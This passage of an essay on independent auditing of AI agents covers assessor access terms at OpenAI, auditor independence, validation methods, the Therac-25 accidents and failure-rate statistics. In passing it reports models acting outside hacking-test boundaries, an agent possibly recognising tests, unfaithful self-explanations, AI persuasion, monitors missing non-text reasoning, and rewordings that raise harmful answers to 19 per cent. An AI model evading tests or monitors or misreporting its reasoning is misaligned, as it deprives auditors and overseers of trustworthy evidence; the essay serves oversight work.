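OpenAI says, in a post quoted by ITPro, that besides code, data and partly trained models, assessors will receive access to monitoring systems and technical documentation where an evaluation requires them. OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but UA.News reports that the company has agreed not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable.

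The terms for talking to staff are stricter. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. Apollo can't publish anything based on those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a weekend, Apollo could publish this after finding the gap in the logs. If the logs no longer existed and OpenAI declined to confirm the account, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, and explain how that limited its conclusions. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be wrong and a published rumour could do unfair damage. But it makes staff accounts hardest to use when records are missing, which is when an auditor most needs those accounts.

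Critics say the agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. thezvi points out that the assessors have no access to Slack, where OpenAI's staff message one another. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. According to thezvi, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed regard the agreements as a retreat from the September pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why they were still discussing it after Altman's public commitment.

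OpenAI says the agreements support its commitments under the White House accord. It says it developed its procedures with input from the assessors to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. It also plans further embedded assessments.

The critics are right that this isn't employee-level access, since an ordinary employee can read internal messages and talk to colleagues the company hasn't selected. The access may still be enough for some of the questions the assessors have agreed to answer. For example, METR can probably learn a lot about one training run from its records, even without reading Slack.

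### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed the three researchers in October 2026. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had been "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says it remains committed to embedding outside assessors and working closely with independent safety organisations.

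The two accounts could overlap, because a message to an evaluator might also contain information that company policy restricts. An outsider can't tell from these public statements whether the researchers broke a rule, whether the rule was reasonable, or whether OpenAI would have enforced it against someone who sent similar information elsewhere.

Whatever the reason, the case matters to auditors because they often depend on staff to learn which records to ask for. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI for their investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, but needed six days over three visits. Reuters reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. In other cases, missing records may leave no visible gap, and auditors will learn of them only if somebody who knows about them feels able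 to speak.

Fear also makes silence less informative. Suppose a serious incident is missing from the invented company's records, and the auditor interviews ten people who know about it. If each independently has a 20 per cent chance of mentioning it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. Ten interviews in which nobody mentioned such an incident would then be good evidence that none had occurred. If people are afraid and each has only a 2 per cent chance of mentioning it, the chance that at least one does drops to about 18 per cent, and their silence is very little evidence. Silence is also very little evidence if nobody is afraid but the company selects ten people who don't know about the incident.

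Balesni says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to speak and worry that the company will search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He is a party to the dispute, and his account doesn't show how common the fear is. But employees who believe that talking is dangerous will talk less, even if they are wrong. In October, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, Reuters reported. Private interviews help only if staff know which disclosures the company permits, so a written promise that they may answer an auditor's questions would probably help the auditor more than an extra room for interviews.

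### How auditors lose their independence

Arthur Andersen's audits of the American energy company Enron are the best-known failure of auditor independence. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts that Andersen also earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. Enron collapsed in the early 2000s, and thousands of people lost their jobs and pensions.

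Money can affect even an honest auditor's judgment. Koivula and Tlaie say that research on financial auditing shows a systematic bias towards findings that suit management. An auditor who relies on one company for regular contracts may give it the benefit of the doubt in every close case. Former employees of an AI company are among the few people with the skills to audit it, but they may still own shares in it because they often can't sell them for some time. An evaluator who hopes to work at the company may write the report to please a future manager.

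A developer can also choose a friendly auditor, or hire several and publish only a favourable report. Suppose the invented company's claim is false, and any one auditor has a 5 per cent chance of approving it by mistake. If the company quietly hires five, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. Auditors who see the same material tend to make the same mistakes, which would lower this figure, but the company could raise it again by picking firms with lenient methods. Readers can't allow for this without knowing how many auditors the company hired, so an auditor should ask about earlier audits before accepting the work and disclose the answer.

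Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, yet it is paying Accenture directly for its evaluation work. In *Partnering with Accenture*, Anthropic explains that the work is urgent and no settled funding system exists, and says that the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out this contradiction. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but its evaluation team may feel less secure, particularly as Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

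METR can afford to refuse developers' money, as it did for the Hugging Face investigation, because donors committed around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It received $13.6 million in contributions in the whole of 2024. Refusing developers' money removes the incentive that ruined Andersen, but METR still uses developers' models for free and has other ties to them. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, say that METR isn't really independent of Anthropic, because both have close links to the AI safety movement. Shared beliefs could make an auditor less sceptical, although people who take the dangers seriously might also look harder for them.

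Auditors who refuse payment still depend on developers for future access, and this can influence what they publish. METR and Redwood stood by their Hugging Face findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. They also said that they had weighed the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected their judgment in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

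### Who else could pay

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for a top company. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately deep audit costs $1 million or more, so even a $10 million contribution could pay for several. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and companies would change assessors after a set period so that neither side grew too comfortable with the other.

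A fund would make it much harder for a company to reward one auditor for a favorable report. But all the money would still come from the industry, and the companies share an interest in audits that don't slow them down, so much would depend on who sat on the nonprofit's board. Rotation also has a drawback, since a new team may spend months learning what the last one knew.

Governments could instead license the auditors. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, has proposed "independent verification organisations", which a government would authorise to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. A bill before the US Congress includes the idea, and California's governor has signed two laws on it, one creating a state register of AI auditors. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom and has a stake in the proposal, told CNBC that without government oversight auditors could come to depend on AI companies for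 revenue and start "rubber-stamping stuff". Licensing can exclude auditors who are incompetent or own shares in the client. But if the developer still chooses and pays its auditor from among the licensed firms, the auditor still has a reason to please the developer.

Neither pooled funding nor a licence gives an auditor access to a developer's AI system. The law would have to require access, or companies would have to commit to it before knowing what the auditor would find.

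### The developers' case for limits

Developers have good reasons to limit access. They worry that embedded evaluators could carry trade secrets to a rival, and some evaluators work with several developers. METR, for example, has evaluators embedded at Anthropic while it also assesses OpenAI. The details of a training method that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop might fit on a single page, and evaluators bound by a contract would still remember them.

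Access can also be dangerous. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models acted outside the intended boundaries of hacking tests. Testers sometimes lower the safeguards in such tests to measure what a model can do. An auditor with weak security could let a dangerous model reach other people's computers or let someone steal a copy of its weights. Before supplying a version without safeguards, the developer is entitled to ask how the auditor will contain it.

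These reasons support some limits better than others. The danger of an escape justifies strict rules about where and how an auditor runs a model, but it is no reason to withhold the minutes of a release meeting. The risk of misuse mostly justifies keeping certain details out of the published report. Trade secrets are harder because the auditor may need the secret information as evidence. If a developer redesigned its model to do more of its reasoning in numbers and less in readable text, its safety monitors might miss a great deal, and an auditor who couldn't see the architecture might never learn why. Anthropic excludes architecture from METR's access for fear of leaks, although it says it will generally try to share such details, after an internal check, when the stakes justify it.

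Some ways of protecting secrets damage an audit more than others. Reuters reports that the measures under discussion included having company employees watch embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators at one company from working at another at the same time. An observer would make private interviews impossible, and because the field is so small, exclusive contracts would leave some developers without a competent auditor. Anthropic's terms with METR do less harm by keeping what the embedded team learns from the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. If an auditor can already read a company's source code, secrecy alone is a weaker reason for letting the company choose which of its staff the auditor may interview.

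For the hypothetical agent, the auditor could probably accept not seeing the model's architecture, since the claim concerns actions that people can count. They could also let the company remove customers' names and details of how the filter works from the published report. They should insist on customers' logs, a version of the agent without its safeguards, and private interviews with staff they choose. They should also insist on the right to publish whatever they conclude and on full payment in advance. If the company refuses to provide the logs, the auditor should either agree with the company on a more modest claim or decline the work.

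## Building confidence through use and dialogue

Once auditors have access, they can start using the system and discussing it with the people who built it and the people who will depend on it. Engineers who build computer simulations have argued for decades that this kind of use and discussion is a large part of validation, and most of their reasons apply to AI as well. But use and discussion can also lead people to trust a system that doesn't deserve it, and some errors of this kind are more likely with AI.

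### Validation as a gradual gain in confidence

The argument comes mainly from system dynamics, a method that Jay Forrester developed at MIT for simulating how quantities such as orders, inventory and staff numbers affect one another over time. A company might use such a simulation to decide whether to build a factory, so its managers need to know how far to trust it.

One early view was that a simulation should be proved true. Lane (2015), in *Validity is a Matter of Confidence*, traces this view to an influential 1967 method by Naylor and Finger, which made the final decision depend on the simulation's predictions. Forrester and Senge took a different view in *Tests for Building Confidence in System Dynamics Models* (1980). In their account, quoted by Balderstone in *Increasing User Confidence in System Dynamics Models*, validation begins as the builder of a simulation finds that it behaves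 plausibly, and then extends to people who had no part in building it. Barlas (1994), in *Model validation in System Dynamics*, similarly defines validation as "establishing confidence in the usefulness of a model with respect to its purpose". He thinks this happens gradually, from the first sketch of the model until after people have acted on its results.

Barlas and Carpenter (1990) argued that the two sides disagreed about the philosophy of science. Critics who wanted a formal, objective test assumed that knowledge is an objective picture of reality, so a model is either correct or incorrect and can be checked against the facts. Their earlier conference paper, *A Fundamental Philosophy of Science Question and Validation of System Dynamics Models* (Barlas and Carpenter, 1987), called this approach "confrontational" and their own "conversational". In a conversational approach, people give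 reasons for relying on a model and others challenge those reasons. People can judge a model valid this way, although nobody can prove that it is.

There are also practical reasons to distrust a one-time test. An analyst who compares a simulation's average output with the real average hopes to find no statistically significant difference, but with little data they will often get this result even if the simulation is wrong. As Barlas points out, such a test gives strong evidence only when the simulation fails it. Sterman (1983), in *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models*, adds that a match with past data is weak evidence, because a modeller can always fit any set of data as closely as they like. Many different mechanisms can produce the same output, so system dynamicists want the right behaviour for the right reasons. They will reject a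 simulation if one of its equations contradicts a known cause, however good the output looks.

These writers all wanted to keep formal tests. Barlas treats test results as material for the conversation, and Sterman thought his colleagues looked sloppy when they didn't measure how well their models fitted the data. In *Formal aspects of model validity and validation in system dynamics* (1996), Barlas complained that the field had put little effort into validation of any kind.

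An auditor should be careful with the word "confidence" in this literature, where it often means only that users trust the model. According to Lane, the operations researcher Saul Gass regarded confidence as a judgment by a model's users, not an attribute of the model. Balderstone hopes to win users' "buy-in", but managers could accept a bad model after a pleasant workshop. *Validation in Simulation* (Kleindorfer, O'Neill and Ganeshan, 1998) suggests a stricter standard, under which the modeller has a professional duty to argue responsibly for a simulation's validity even though no fixed procedure can settle it. By that standard, use and dialogue help an audit only if they produce reasons that someone who wasn't present could check.

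### Forrester and Senge's tests

Forrester and Senge proposed 17 tests: five of a simulation's structure, eight of its behaviour and four of the policies people draw from it. Zagonel and Corbet, in *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling*, phrase most of these tests as questions. Several of the tests also apply to the invented agent.

| Test | Question about a simulation | Question about the agent |
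|---|---|---|
| Structure verification | Does the structure fit what people know about the real system? | Do the permissions, action filter and approval step work as the engineers describe? |
| Extreme conditions | Does it respond plausibly to extreme shocks and policies? | What does it do when the disk is full, or when 5,000 accounts need closing at once? |
| Boundary adequacy | Does the behaviour change when the model takes in more of its surroundings? | Does it act differently when another company's agent is working on the same files? |
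| Behaviour sensitivity | Does the behaviour change when assumptions vary within a plausible range? | Does an equally natural rewording of the request change what it does? |
| Surprise behaviour | Does it produce behaviour that nobody had noticed before? | Does it do things that neither customer nor developer expected, and can anybody explain them? |
| Family member | Can it reproduce what happens in other systems of the same kind? | Do the patterns that the auditor found at a bank also hold at a school? |

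Zagonel and Corbet worried that modellers would treat a list like this as boxes to tick with as little effort as possible. They also quoted a colleague who feared that 17 tests are so daunting that many people use none. An auditor would do better to choose the few tests relevant to unauthorised actions and carry them out thoroughly.

Barlas wanted modellers to check the structure first, equation by equation, and to measure the accuracy of the behaviour only once they had enough confidence in the structure. This order is harder to follow with AI. An auditor can do a similar check on the software around an AI model, such as the filter, but nobody can say what each of the model's billions of weights represents in the world. The auditor therefore has to work out much of the structure from the behaviour. Barlas describes some tests for this purpose, including the extreme-condition and sensitivity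 tests, which can expose a structural flaw indirectly. These tests are probably the most useful part of his scheme for an AI auditor.

### Confirmed but not proved

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that nobody can prove a model of a natural system true. They were writing about simulations of groundwater and similar systems, which governments use to decide matters such as where to bury nuclear waste. Proof is possible in a closed system, such as a piece of mathematics, where the meaning of every symbol is fixed, but groundwater is an open system. Nobody has measured all the rock, so the modeller has to make assumptions about the gaps, and conditions may change in ways that the model leaves out.

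In an open system, a correct prediction doesn't prove the theory behind it, because a false theory can also predict correctly. Logicians call the mistake of treating it as proof "affirming the consequent". Suppose the auditor's theory is that the agent respects its permissions. This implies that it will leave an administrator's password alone, and in 50 trials it does. An agent that never noticed the password, or one that had learned to recognise a test, would have behaved the same way.

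Two faults can also cancel each other out. The agent might be bad at judging which folders are out of date, while a wrongly set permission stops it from deleting any. The agent will seem careful to the customer until somebody corrects the permission.

Oreskes and colleagues accept that correct predictions confirm a theory to some degree, and that more numerous and varied predictions confirm it more strongly. The auditor's theory gets much more support from 50 trials with passwords in different places, where the agent's reasoning text shows that it noticed them, than from 50 near-copies of one trial.

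No claim about the world could meet this argument's standard of proof, not even the claim that a well-tested bridge will stand for another week. So the lack of proof can't be a reason to reject one audit rather than another, but it is a good reason to avoid the phrase "verified safe". Oreskes and colleagues thought that words like "verified" and "validated" push people towards a favourable result and discourage further scrutiny.

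Their warning about calibration is more directly useful. Modellers sometimes adjust a simulation to fit half of their data and then "verify" it on the other half. According to Oreskes and colleagues, the second comparison usually goes badly, so the modeller adjusts the simulation again, and the supposed verification becomes part of the calibration. The same thing happens in an audit if the company patches its agent after every failure and asks the auditor to repeat the same trials. By the fifth round, a perfect score mostly shows that the company can fix the failures it hears about. The auditor should hold back some trials that the company has never seen.

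Oreskes and colleagues mention artificial intelligence models only in passing, as probably having the same problem. An auditor builds a description of an AI agent to predict what it will do for customers who keep giving it new work, and the argument applies to that description. The agent itself, unlike a groundwater simulation, isn't supposed to describe anything.

### A procedure for an AI system

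For the invented agent, the work could go as follows:

1. The auditor recruits 12 system administrators from different kinds of customer, without letting the company choose them.
2. Before each trial, the auditor and the administrator separately write down what they expect the agent to do.
3. The administrators give the agent ordinary work on copies of their own systems, and then probe it freely with odd requests, contradictory instructions and follow-up questions.
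4. They ask the agent why it acted as it did, and test its answer.
5. They log every surprise, including the pleasant ones.
6. The auditor takes the log to the developer's staff and asks them to explain it.

People need to write down their predictions before each trial because, once they have seen a result, they easily persuade themselves that they expected it. The auditor also needs a baseline to compare the score with. Suppose that in 100 trials the agent simply does the job 90 times, and in the other 10 it stops, asks for permission or does something extra. Someone who knew nothing about the agent could predict "it will do the job" every time and be right 90 times. An auditor who foresees 7 of the 10 exceptions and wrongly expects 2 others is right 88 + 7 = 95 times. That is only slightly better overall, but predicting "it will do the job" every time misses all 10 exceptions. The 3 exceptions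 the auditor missed probably deserve more attention than the 95 correct predictions.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a current form of expert use called subject-matter expert probing. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited a panel of experts to try their own biological scenarios from beginning to end. The experts used a "helpful-only" model, which answers even harmful requests, so that refusals would not hide its capabilities. They scored how much it could help an expert like themselves compared with a novice, and noted where it gave material help with individual steps and where it gave only less helpful summaries. OpenAI distinguishes this from red teaming, in which testers attack particular safeguards.

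Probing by experts can find dangers that a fixed list of questions would miss, because the experts draw on their own understanding of how the work is done. But they have to guess what a novice could do with the system's answers. An experienced biologist may fill in a missing step without noticing, or assume that a beginner would be lost when the beginner would just ask the system again. The auditor could check these guesses by watching beginners use the system on a harmless task of similar difficulty.

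Readers also can't learn much from the exercise unless they see the evidence. OpenAI's account omits the number of experts and their scores, although the company says it described the work in the system cards for both launches. The contract terms that OpenAI published with the account make the outputs of unreleased models confidential and require testers to get written approval to publish. Outsiders could therefore see an expert's overall judgment without the answers that led to it.

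Questions to the developer's staff work best when they lead to something the auditor can test. Balderstone recommends eight rules, the Categories of Legitimate Reservation, which require critics to say what kind of objection they are making. Suppose an engineer says the agent leaves passwords alone because it was trained to ask first. An auditor could raise an "additional cause" reservation, that the filter may be stopping it. They could then apply the "predicted effects" rule. If training is the cause, the agent should still ask first when the filter is off, which the auditor can test the same afternoon. Balderstone also likes the rules because they spare the builder's feelings by forbidding critics to call a model "just plain wrong", but an auditor should remain free to say so.

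Auditors and the developer should record where they agreed and disagreed. When OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss, a model whose weights anybody can download, it trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing the method and results instead of repeating the expensive training. OpenAI says it changed the final training process in response, and published which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected others. Readers can then dispute a particular rejection, which they couldn't do if OpenAI had only said it consulted experts.

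A log of surprises is useful only if somebody investigates them. *Diagnosing Surprise Model Behavior* (Mass, 1981) describes how a simulation of the American economy unexpectedly produced long waves of growth and decline. The researchers compared the result with the literature and with economic data, and came to believe that the simulation had revealed something real. Investigating a surprise can therefore raise confidence in a model. But investigators can also explain away a fault, and many economists still doubt that such long waves exist. The auditor should therefore ask for a new prediction with each explanation, and leave the log entry open until somebody has tested the prediction.

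The auditor also has to decide when to stop. If the administrators log 40 surprises in the first week, 12 in the second and 3 in the third, the auditor may now understand the agent, or the administrators may have run out of ideas. A fresh group of users can help show which explanation is right. If newcomers from a hospital log 25 surprises in their first week, the decline was due more to the first group's habits than to the agent.

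### What use and dialogue do well

Trial use is particularly good at finding wrong requirements. Suppose a customer tells the agent to close all inactive accounts, and it closes the account of a woman on maternity leave because the personnel system lists her as inactive. The customer requested the action, so it isn't unauthorised under the claim's definition, and an auditor who tested only against that definition would record a success. An administrator would see at once that nobody wanted this, and the auditor could then ask for a better definition or say in the report that the claim doesn't cover such cases.

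Users also give the agent tasks that the developer never considered. One administrator might ask it to find out who has been reading the director's email, and another might put it in charge of a machine that controls the heating. The claim covers only routine tasks. If a fifth of what people want from the agent falls outside that description, they will be less protected than they expect even if the claim is true, and the auditor may learn this sooner from a week of observation than from the specification.

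The written predictions show whether the auditor understands the agent well enough to predict its behavior in new situations. This matters because the trials are far too few to measure the claimed rate directly, and customers will meet situations that the trials didn't cover. If the auditor keeps failing to predict what the agent does with ordinary files, they have little basis for judging how it will behave when something unusual happens.

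### How use and dialogue mislead

People mostly try familiar cases. An administrator who finds wording that works will keep using it, and will stop giving the agent jobs it does badly. After six months, they may have had thousands of good experiences with a small part of what the agent could do. The auditor can use customers' logs to see which kinds of task the trials have missed, and assign those to people who wouldn't have chosen them. The auditor can also include extreme cases, because, as Barlas notes, it is often easier to say what should happen under extreme conditions than under normal ones. People may argue for a long time about which of 300 accounts the agent should close, but they can easily agree that it should close no leavers' accounts if nobody has left the company.

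Fluent answers can raise trust without being more reliable. We often treat a person's clear, assured explanation as a sign of competence, and sometimes it is, but a language model can describe a botched job as smoothly as a successful one. Experts should therefore judge the agent's work from the customer's system records before they read its summary. The auditor can also measure the effect of the explanations by giving half of the graders only the records and the other half both the records and the agent's explanation. If the second group passes more of the botched jobs, the explanations are making graders worse at catching failures.

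A system's account of its reasons may not describe the process that produced its action. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) gives a simple example. Researchers looked inside a Claude model as it added 36 and 59, and found one path that estimated the answer and another that worked out the last digit. When they asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. This mismatch does not require an intention to deceive, since a model can learn to do arithmetic one way and explain it another.

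Auditors can treat an agent's explanation of its behavior as a hypothesis and test it by changing whatever the explanation cites. Suppose the agent says it didn't delete a folder because a label marked it as evidence in a lawsuit. The auditor removes the label from an otherwise identical copy and runs the task again. If the agent still keeps the folder, the label wasn't necessary, and the stated reason is at best incomplete. If it now deletes the folder, the result supports the explanation, although the auditor should repeat the test with other folders.

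AI systems can also persuade the people who talk with them. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Auditing a system is different from being asked for a donation, and an auditor who is on guard may be harder to persuade. Still, it would be rash to let the person who signs the audit opinion spend three weeks talking with the agent about whether it is trustworthy.

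The auditor can divide the work to reduce this risk. One group talks with the system. A second group draws conclusions from the predictions, the actions and the log, using criteria that both groups agreed on beforehand, and doesn't read the system's arguments in its own favour. The same division helps when auditors deal with the developer's staff, who may be honest and likeable but still wrong about their product.

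### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how the manufacturer and the hospitals had come to trust it.

Some of that trust came from earlier use. AECL had reused software from older machines, including the Therac-20, which had independent hardware to stop the beam if something was wrong. AECL left out some of this hardware on the Therac-25 and relied more on the software. Its 1983 safety analysis excluded remaining software errors, on the grounds that extensive testing on a simulator and in the field had reduced them. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, NASA's managers took similar comfort from past flights.

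The Therac-20 had one of the same faults. At a teaching centre in Chicago, new students typed in unusual patterns, and the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers. The hardware was protecting patients from the software, so years of safe treatment had shown only that the two were safe together. Similarly, the company might tell an auditor that version 2 of the invented agent completed 20 million tasks without an incident. If a person had to approve every deletion in version 2, the auditor should treat that record as poor evidence about a version that deletes files by itself.

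At a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, staff had treated more than 500 patients with the Therac-25 before the first accident there, in March 1986. The operator had typed the code for X-rays instead of electrons, moved the cursor up and corrected it. If an operator finished such a correction within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, the software could miss the change and leave the machine in a dangerous state. A beginner would usually have been too slow to cause this. The operator had become faster with practice, so she was now using the machine under conditions that the earlier treatments hadn't covered.

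The display showed only "Malfunction 54" and reported too small a dose. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 similar malfunctions on some days, and staff could usually press a key and carry on. Somebody could have logged and explained each message, but operators of these machines had seen so many that they no longer found them surprising.

Talking to the developer made things worse at first. According to the Tyler hospital's physicist, AECL told him that the machine couldn't overdose a patient and that it knew of no other case, although it had already investigated an accident in Hamilton, Ontario. The hospital put the machine back into service, and three weeks after the first accident there, it overdosed a second patient. If the physicist had asked to see the incident reports, he might have learned about the Hamilton accident before the second overdose.

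After the second accident, the physicist and the operator repeated what she had typed until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. When an AECL engineer reported that he couldn't reproduce the fault, the physicist explained that he had to type faster.

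## Working out what a run of successful tests shows

The Tyler hospital treated 500 patients with its Therac-25 before the first accident there. Even if every one of those treatments counts as a fair test, 500 successes can't rule out a machine that overdoses one patient in 170. An auditor can use the same short calculation to work out what any run of successful tests shows.

### The 3/n bound

Suppose a system fails each task with the same probability *p*, and the result of one task has no effect on the next. The chance that it gets through one task is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it gets through *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a long clean run would take a lot of luck. The auditor can therefore look for the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

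(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an auditor runs n independent tests and sees no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were any higher, the auditor would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures. The 99 per cent bound is about 4.6/n.

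In the invented audit, 10,000 clean tasks give an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the rate of serious unauthorised actions. The agent will do a million tasks a month, so the test results are compatible with up to 300 such actions a month, but the company claims fewer than one. The auditor would need three million clean tasks to lower the bound to one in a million.

The agent could do three million tasks in three months at its normal pace, so time isn't the main obstacle. But if setting up and checking each test cost $10, the tests would cost $30 million, about 30 times the price of a moderately deep audit.

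A perfect agent would produce the same clean run, so the bound doesn't mean that the agent will take 300 serious actions a month. The probability that the rate is below 3 in 10,000 depends on how likely the auditor thought each rate was before the tests, so the bound alone doesn't show that this probability is 95 per cent.

### What one failure does

Suppose that one of the 10,000 tasks ends in a serious unauthorised action. The auditor now needs the value of *p* at which one failure or none would happen 5 per cent of the time. For small *p*, the chance of no failures is about e⁻ⁿᵖ and the chance of exactly one is about *np* × e⁻ⁿᵖ, so the equation is:

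e⁻ⁿᵖ × (1 + *np*) = 0.05

The solution is *np* ≈ 4.7, so the bound rises from 3/*n* to 4.7/*n*, or about 470 serious actions a month.

The failure damages the company's claim far more than the modest change in the bound suggests. If the real rate were one in a million, the chance of any failure in 10,000 tasks would be only about 1 per cent. Suppose an auditor is 90 per cent confident in the claim before testing, and thinks the rate is 20 in a million if the claim is false. After 10,000 clean tasks, their confidence rises only to just under 92 per cent, because an agent with the worse rate would also complete them all without failure 82 per cent of the time. After one failure, it drops to about 35 per cent. The tests are therefore worth running mainly because they might refute the claim.

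### How long a clean record is likely to last

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approached the problem in a way that is closer to what a buyer wants to know, namely how long the system will keep working. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence comes in. For an observer who starts with a particular kind of complete ignorance, the chance that a system which has run for time *t*₀ without failure will survive a further time *t* is:

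*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000.

After 10,000 tasks without a serious action, the hypothetical agent has an even chance of completing the next 10,000, about seven hours' work, without one. Its chance of completing a whole month of 1,000,000 tasks without one is 10,000 divided by 1,010,000, or about 1 per cent.

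An observer with relevant experience doesn't have to start from ignorance, but their conclusion then depends almost entirely on what they believed before the test. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a system that should have an even chance of lasting a million hours, when the testers can run it for only 1,000. Anyone who is confident after the test that the system meets this target must essentially have been confident of it already.

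The developer's record is an obvious source for that belief. If *n* earlier products all met their targets, and the observer knows nothing else, the chance that the next will do so is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Four successful releases give 5/6, or 83 per cent, and it would take 18 to reach 95 per cent. These figures are probably too high, because the formula assumes that the new release resembles the old ones, and developers usually make new releases to change something.

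The same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about aircraft control software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait 1.1 million years on average to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

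Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives one input a month, and testers can try an input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 16 days. AI agents are somewhere in between. A developer can run thousands of copies at once, which an aircraft manufacturer can't do, but an agent's task may take an hour and somebody has to judge the result.

### Where the assumptions break down

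The 3/*n* bound depends on four assumptions: that the tests are independent, that they match the conditions of real use, that the system stays the same, and that the auditor notices every failure. All four are doubtful for AI agents.

Suppose the auditor made the 10,000 tasks from 200 templates, changing the names, dates and folders to get 50 versions of each. If the agent treats all 50 versions alike, the auditor has run only 200 independent tests, and the bound is 1.5 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent. The right bound is probably in between, because small changes of wording can greatly affect what a language model does. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often several models would answer harmful requests. For Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was slightly less than one in a million when the request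 was for the "best way to spread xenophobic attitudes", but 19 per cent when the request was for how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread", the worst of 25 rewordings.

Failures in real use also tend to come in groups. Every customer runs the same model, so a software update that causes one copy of the agent to fail may cause them all to fail on the same day. An average of one serious action a month could mean none for two years and then 24 in a day.

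The tests also have to match the operational profile, which is the mix of tasks, users and conditions that the system will meet. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability depends on where it is used, and the same operating system may fail far more often at one site than at another. They knew of no way to calculate software's reliability in one environment from tests in a different one.

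AI developers can now use their own records to get closer to the real profile. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations and has a new model write the next reply in each. OpenAI counts the bad replies to forecast how common they will be after release, and later repeats the count on real traffic. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, OpenAI tried this on four models with about 1.3 million conversations and fixed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real data. When the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92 per cent of the time.

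That is a good result for a forecast of direction, but a claim such as one in a million also requires knowing the size of the rate. Even if one model had given 1.3 million clean replies, the bound would be about 2.3 in a million. The method also tests one reply at a time and may not fully reproduce the state of the tools a model is using, which matters more for an agent than for a chatbot. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get this kind of data because the conversations are private, which is another reason for an external auditor to insist on customers' logs.

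Even with the right tasks, the test environment may be wrong. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes tests of customer-service agents in which engineers replaced any tool that could change something with a stand-in that returned plausible answers. The tests caught faulty tool calls before customers encountered them, but did not cover side effects and lasting changes, which are the subject of the claim about the invented agent. If a stand-in reports that it deleted a folder without deleting anything, the auditor can't discover that the real command also deletes the backup.

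Some users will be attackers, who choose whatever is most likely to work. *SCARCE* (2026) estimates the rate of safety violations for a population in which a stated fraction of users is hostile. This makes the assumption about hostile users explicit, but somebody still has to supply the fraction, and it could rise sharply the week after a successful attack appears online.

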